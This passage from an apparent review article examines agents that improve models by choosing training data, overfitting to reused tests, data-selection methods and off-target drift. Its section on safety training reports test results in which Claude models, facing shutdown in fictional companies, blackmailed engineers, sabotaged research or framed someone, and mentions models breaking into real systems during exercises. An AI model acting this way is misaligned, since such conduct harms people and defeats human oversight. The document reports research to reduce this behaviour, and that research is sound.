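Researchers helped design the cycle in the systems above. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when they have to decide for themselves. Each agent had to improve the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, by writing or selecting its training data. It could train a version, see its score and failures, and try again, with a limit of 16 hours and $500 of training costs. It couldn't change the training software or the test.

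Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 runs. Two were versions of Claude Code, using Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and two were versions of Codex, using gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-5.6-terra. Stronger models have since come out. The table shows the trained models' final scores in per cent. The SWE-bench tests cover software repair, Terminal-Bench covers command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science questions.

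| Benchmark | Before training | Worst agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0 | 33.0 | 46.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 |

In 20 of the 24 runs, the final model was better than the original. In the other four it was worse, even though the agent could choose among all the versions it had trained. Two of those four runs were on GPQA Diamond, where the original model was already fairly good. No agent was best at everything, and a different agent did best on each of the three software repair tests.

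These totals show only net losses, so training probably broke something that worked in more than four runs.

Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't improve reliably from feedback. In 14 of the 24 runs, a later version beat the first one. In 23 runs, the agent kept going after reaching its best score. It finished below that score in 18 of them and matched it in the other five.

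The second result is less informative than it seems, because an agent that continues after its best score can only end with an equal or lower one. The first result is also weak evidence of learning. If an agent trained five equally good versions and their scores differed only by luck, there would be an 80% chance that at least one later version beat the first, ignoring ties.

Some improvements are more convincing because of their size. None of Sonnet 5's first eight usable versions scored above 15% on AIME, but the ninth scored 55%. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of gpt-5.6-sol's versions rose from 3% to 9%. It started with examples of successful repairs, then added examples of reviewing the changes, testing them and submitting the result. When it used invented examples of the submission step, the score dropped from 8% to 7%. With real submissions from successful attempts, the score reached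 9%. The difference between 7% and 9% is only two tasks in 100, so the overall rise is better evidence than the comparison between invented and real submissions.

In a separate experiment, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself on SWE-bench Pro. The original model scored 33%. The first version to finish training scored 8%, partly because a conversion script had dropped the tools' replies. After fixing the data, the agent raised the score to 21%. It then trained a version on one tiny example for a single step, to test whether training itself was lowering the score. This version should have been almost identical to the original, but it scored 22%, the best of all the attempts. Some of the apparent drop may therefore come from chance or from differences in how the service ran the models, rather than from the data.

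### When one test steers every round

MM-DataLoop's final score and the RSIBench-Data scores have a common weakness. The questions that measured the result had also guided the search.

A development set is a set of questions that developers use to compare versions during their work. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions and every version has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score, which is its typical deviation through luck, is

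√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

If a developer tests ten equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. The winner will appear to have an accuracy of about 52.4%. With 34 versions, the excess is about 3.3 points. The excess is larger on smaller tests. With 100 questions, the number in four of the RSIBench-Data benchmarks, the best of only five versions will score almost 6 points too high.

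Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the errors in their scores aren't independent and the effect is smaller. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for ten versions drops from 2.4 points to about 1.7.

Testing the winning model again removes some of the luck from its score. Meng and colleagues did this for their final results, and the score of the model that Sonnet 5 had trained for GPQA Diamond fell from 64% to 52%. But the second test used the same questions, so the new score still includes any advantage the model has on them.

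Repeated rounds make the problem worse, as they did with Schröder's old exam. A rule in MM-DataLoop's memory records which changes helped on five particular benchmarks. If a change helped only by luck, the rule can still influence many later rounds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed the classic remedy in *The reusable holdout*. Software keeps the held-out questions hidden and controls what the developer learns about them:

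1. The developer submits a version of the model. The software measures its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, the software reports only the training accuracy. The developer learns that the version has not overfitted, and almost nothing else about the held-out data.
3. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the software reports the held-out accuracy with some random noise added. This uses up part of a fixed budget.
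4. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

The software also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out individual answers by submitting many slightly different versions. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data.

In one demonstration, Dwork and colleagues used data with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary held-out set to choose variables got a classifier that seemed to be right more than 60% of the time. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

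The noise makes this method impractical for small tests such as AIME, whose scores are already imprecise. The MM-DataLoop, EvoSyn and RSIBench-Data papers don't mention using the method.

EvoSyn takes a simpler precaution by keeping one set of questions out of the cycle until the end. Its Reflector receives failures only from the diagnostic tasks, and the official test tasks don't influence the data. But the test tasks use the same environments, tools and rules as the diagnostic tasks, so the results don't show whether the student would do better with unfamiliar tools.

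MM-DataLoop has no untouched test set. Its three random deletions differed by up to half a point, so chance could explain the order of its best rounds but is unlikely to explain the whole 5.3-point gain. That gain may still be specific to the five benchmarks. RSIBench-Data also lacks an untouched test set, and Meng and colleagues recommend private or newly written tasks for future versions. The Baidu study calculated its weakness scores from GSM8K, MathQA and MATH, so the AIME questions did not influence its choice of data. Its gains were largest on AIME, though those exams are short.

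## Does repair reach beyond the failures that were found?

Training data chosen from failures is deliberately narrow. It can leave out material the model still needs to learn and can damage abilities the model already has. Researchers measured both effects in 2026. Anthropic's work on safety training shows a related problem, in which a model behaves well in situations like those in its training data but badly in others.

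### Hard examples or varied ones?

Choosing hard examples tends to reduce variety, as when writers who tried to fool BERT asked few questions about dates. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested what happens when software picks the hard examples from an existing training set. They used five scores of difficulty:

- Perplexity is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
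- Confidence is the average probability of the correct answer over several passes through the training data. Low confidence counts as difficult.
- Variability is how much that probability changes between passes.
- Variance of gradients is how much the model's sensitivity to each word of the question changes between passes.
- Pointwise V-usable information is how much the question helps the model predict the answer, compared with a copy that trained on the answers alone. A low value counts as difficult.

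Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. They ranked the examples by difficulty using five different scores and, for each score, trained on only the hardest 1% to 75%. Random selection was usually competitive with the best score and often better than all five.

To find out why, they grouped the training examples into clusters, using the model's own internal representation of each example. They then compared each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the selected data, Q. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

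½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over all clusters. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. Suppose the full data fall into two equal clusters. With base-2 logarithms, a selection that takes 80% of its examples from one cluster has a divergence of 0.07, and a selection that takes all of them from one cluster has a divergence of 0.31.

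Random selections were always the closest to the full data. Across methods and amounts of data, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so selections that resembled the full data more closely tended to produce better models. Size probably explains part of this, because three quarters of the data will resemble the whole more closely than 1% does and will also train a better model because it is larger. Pandia and colleagues claim only a correlation and leave causation to later work.

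They also built a method that selects for coverage alone. To choose 1,000 examples, it divides the data into 1,000 clusters and takes one example at random from each. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random selection, presumably because a random sample of fairly uniform data already covers most of it. Taking the hardest example from each cluster did not help, and sometimes lowered accuracy when the selection was small.

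The method did better on Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains. Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, and the model got ten tries at each one.

| Benchmark and share of data | Highest perplexity | Highest gradient variance | Random | Coverage | All data |
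|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1% | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| MMLU, 25% | 61.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH, 1% | 11.5 | 45.7 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| BBH, 25% | 48.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval, 1% | 6.5 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval, 25% | 31.4 | 32.3 | 37.5 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

The coverage method had the highest score in 10 of the 15 combinations of benchmark and amount of data, so the paper's claim that it outperforms all other methods is too strong. Many of its leads were also small, such as the 2.7-point lead over random selection on HumanEval, which is about four problems.

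The worst results came from very small sets of hard examples. After training on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity, the model scored 11.5% on BBH and 6.5% on HumanEval, but its MMLU score barely fell, so it had probably not lost much knowledge. MMLU requires only the letter of an answer, while BBH and HumanEval require longer replies, so the model may have learned an unsuitable way of writing them.

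These results are a warning for methods like STAT, but they do not refute them. A difficulty score ranks examples by how hard they are for the model, and an example can score high because of odd wording or a wrong answer key. STAT instead chooses problems that train a skill the model lacks, and these may be easy.

The models' starting points also differed. Pandia and colleagues chose tasks on which ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least ten points, so their models still had a lot to learn from the whole task. STAT's student models had already trained on the MATH problems, and training Llama-3.2-3B on the full set again helped much less than training it on STAT's selection from that set, even though the full set had perfect coverage. Coverage probably matters most when the material is new to the model. Variety among the failures may matter too, since Huang and colleagues attributed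 the shrinking gains in their ProbeLLM experiment to near-duplicates.

### One missing case

A gap in the training data can be very specific. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to manage simulated purchases. The model should withdraw a planned action when the evidence or permission behind it disappears, unless something else still justifies the action.

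The original training data did not teach that exception, and the model trained on it wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid justification. Abouzahra then added examples of it to the data and trained three more models, each of which wrongly withdrew at most one of the 34.

Both training sets also lacked cases where actions are acceptable separately but not together, so the agent has to scale one of them back. In these cases, all four fine-tuned models scaled an action back less often than two larger models without the special training. This weakness didn't show in the overall scores, because the fine-tuned models made the right decision 77% to 92% of the time, compared with 45% to 63% for the larger models.

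Abouzahra trained each model only once and changed several things in the data together, so the experiment is weak evidence about what caused the results. The models that handled combinations better were also more than twice as large, and may have been better at combinations from the start.

### A limit on side effects

Fine-tuning can also change abilities that have nothing to do with its purpose. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, call this off-target drift, and measure it in three ways:

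- Behavioural drift is the change in the model's scores on tests of other abilities.
- Realised drift is how far the trained model's probabilities for each token differ from the original model's, on text from those tests.
- Predicted drift is an estimate made before training, based on how sensitive the original model's outputs are to changes in its weights.

SAFE-DRIFT uses predicted drift to choose training data. The developer supplies a large pool of candidates, a few examples of the target ability, and a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method looks for the small change in weights, Δ, that would help the target ability most without exceeding a drift budget, ρ:

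maximise −gᵀΔ, subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ

Here g is the direction that would increase the error on the target examples fastest, so −gᵀΔ is the expected improvement. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how much each possible change in the weights would alter the outputs on the reference prompts. There is also a limit on the size of Δ. When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to

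−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number that depends on the budget. Suppose two directions would help the target equally, but one causes 25 times as much drift as the other. If their entries in F are 25 and 1, and α is 1, the best change is 13 times as large in the cheaper direction (1/2 compared with 1/26). A larger budget raises α and makes the two more equal. With no limit on drift, the method would simply follow the target, as LESS does.

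SAFE-DRIFT then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to this change. The match is never exact, and real training takes many steps, so the budget does not guarantee a limit on the final drift.

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on a quarter of a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions. The target was MedQA, a medical test. The reference set came from TruthfulQA and from BBQ, a test of social bias. The table shows score changes in percentage points. DSIR selects text whose wording resembles the target examples, and Prismatic Synthesis selects for variety.

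| Selection method | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| DSIR | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT had the smallest loss on TruthfulQA, but its medical gain was less than half that of random selection. The MedQA test had fewer than 256 questions, so the two gains differ by under five questions, averaged over three training runs.

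The loss of improvement on the target was large here because 77% of the candidates helped the target partly through weight changes that also affected the reference prompts. The loss was much smaller when Jung and colleagues trained the model to program and tried to preserve its behaviour on a test of stereotypes. The HumanEval score rose by 13.2 points with SAFE-DRIFT and 13.6 with random selection. In an experiment with emotional support conversations, only 8% of the candidates had this overlap, and the score on GSM8K, which measured the ability to be protected, rose by 8.4 points.

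Predicted drift was not a reliable way to compare methods. When Jung and colleagues repeated the programming experiment with five models, SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted drift for all five but the lowest realised drift for only two. With OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT had about a twelfth of the predicted drift of random selection but slightly more realised drift.

A simpler remedy also did well. Jung and colleagues added a training penalty for drift on the reference data and chose the examples with Prismatic Synthesis. The medical score rose by 3.0 points and the reference score by 0.9. In the same comparison, SAFE-DRIFT gained 3.4 points on the medical test and lost 3.5 on the reference. Its medical gain in the main experiment was only 1.5 points, so all these figures are rather uncertain.

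Both remedies depend on the reference set. Jung and colleagues warn that the measurements may understate the damage if the set leaves out an ability the developer wants to keep.

### Safety training for chats and for agents

Safety training can have the same kind of gap. In 2025 Anthropic tested models as agents in fictional companies, where an agent might learn it was about to be shut down and find compromising information about an engineer. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

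Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer account also called *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models to chat. When the researchers ran a smaller version of that training, misbehaviour on the agent tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off. They also argue that reinforcement learning was not the source, because behaviour kept improving during a reinforcement learning run. But that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rewards for other tasks.

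The researchers first tried training on the failures they had found. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

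However, training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. This is overfitting to discovered failures. Kutasov and colleagues point out that it is risky in safety work. The test no longer detects a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

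Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour on the agent tests as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better on the audit. This depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had revised to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

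The advice conversations contained no tools, so the chat format alone can't explain why the earlier safety training fell short. Format still made some difference. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the exercises. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

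In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in two open models. They trained the models on documents explaining the intended values, then on short chats. Misbehaviour on agent tests fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on chats with written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With many more of these chats, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero, so more chat data could partly replace the documents.

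Other models also behave differently in chats and as agents. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools, such as a tool for sending money. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in the chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The model with the lowest figure seldom used tools. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

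Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But it also says that its pre-release tests did not predict serious incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

### Safeguards

The most direct way to check a repair is to test the model on new items of the same failure mode. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that repairs small models already in use, writes new questions before training to confirm that a weakness recurs. Those questions then supply training data, so the developer needs a second set, including items the original model gets right, to measure the result.

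Tests from another source can reveal that a repair is too narrow, as Anthropic's audit did for the repair that used near-copies of the blackmail test. These tests should differ from the training data in format as well as subject, especially if the data consist of chats and the model will use tools.

Control topics, like those AdaVision's researchers used, can reveal damage from a repair. Abouzahra's tests included actions the agent should keep as well as actions it should withdraw, so a model couldn't do well by withdrawing everything. *Pioneer Agent* rechecks a sample of items the model used to pass, and by default accepts a repair only if the model now fails at most two. This limit can be too strict when answers vary by chance. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 100 items, it will fail five on average even without any training, and will stay within the limit only about 12% of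 the time. Rerunning the original model on the same items gives a fairer comparison.

Mixing in general data should help preserve coverage, but the right amount is unclear. Instella-MoE's developers chose half of their mathematics and programming data at random. When *Pioneer Agent* repairs a fine-tuned model, it takes 10% to 20% of the new training data from the earlier set. It restarts from the original base model each time, so the model has to relearn much of what the earlier fine-tuning taught from this small sample.

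The wrong extra data can do harm. Jung and colleagues mixed examples from the stereotype test into their programming data, at 10% or 20% of the total. With three selection methods, the gain on HumanEval dropped from about 12 points to between 1 and 5, and realised drift increased. This is a reason to train a second copy without the extra data and compare the two. It is not evidence against adding general training data, because the added examples were all sentences with stereotypical or anti-stereotypical endings.
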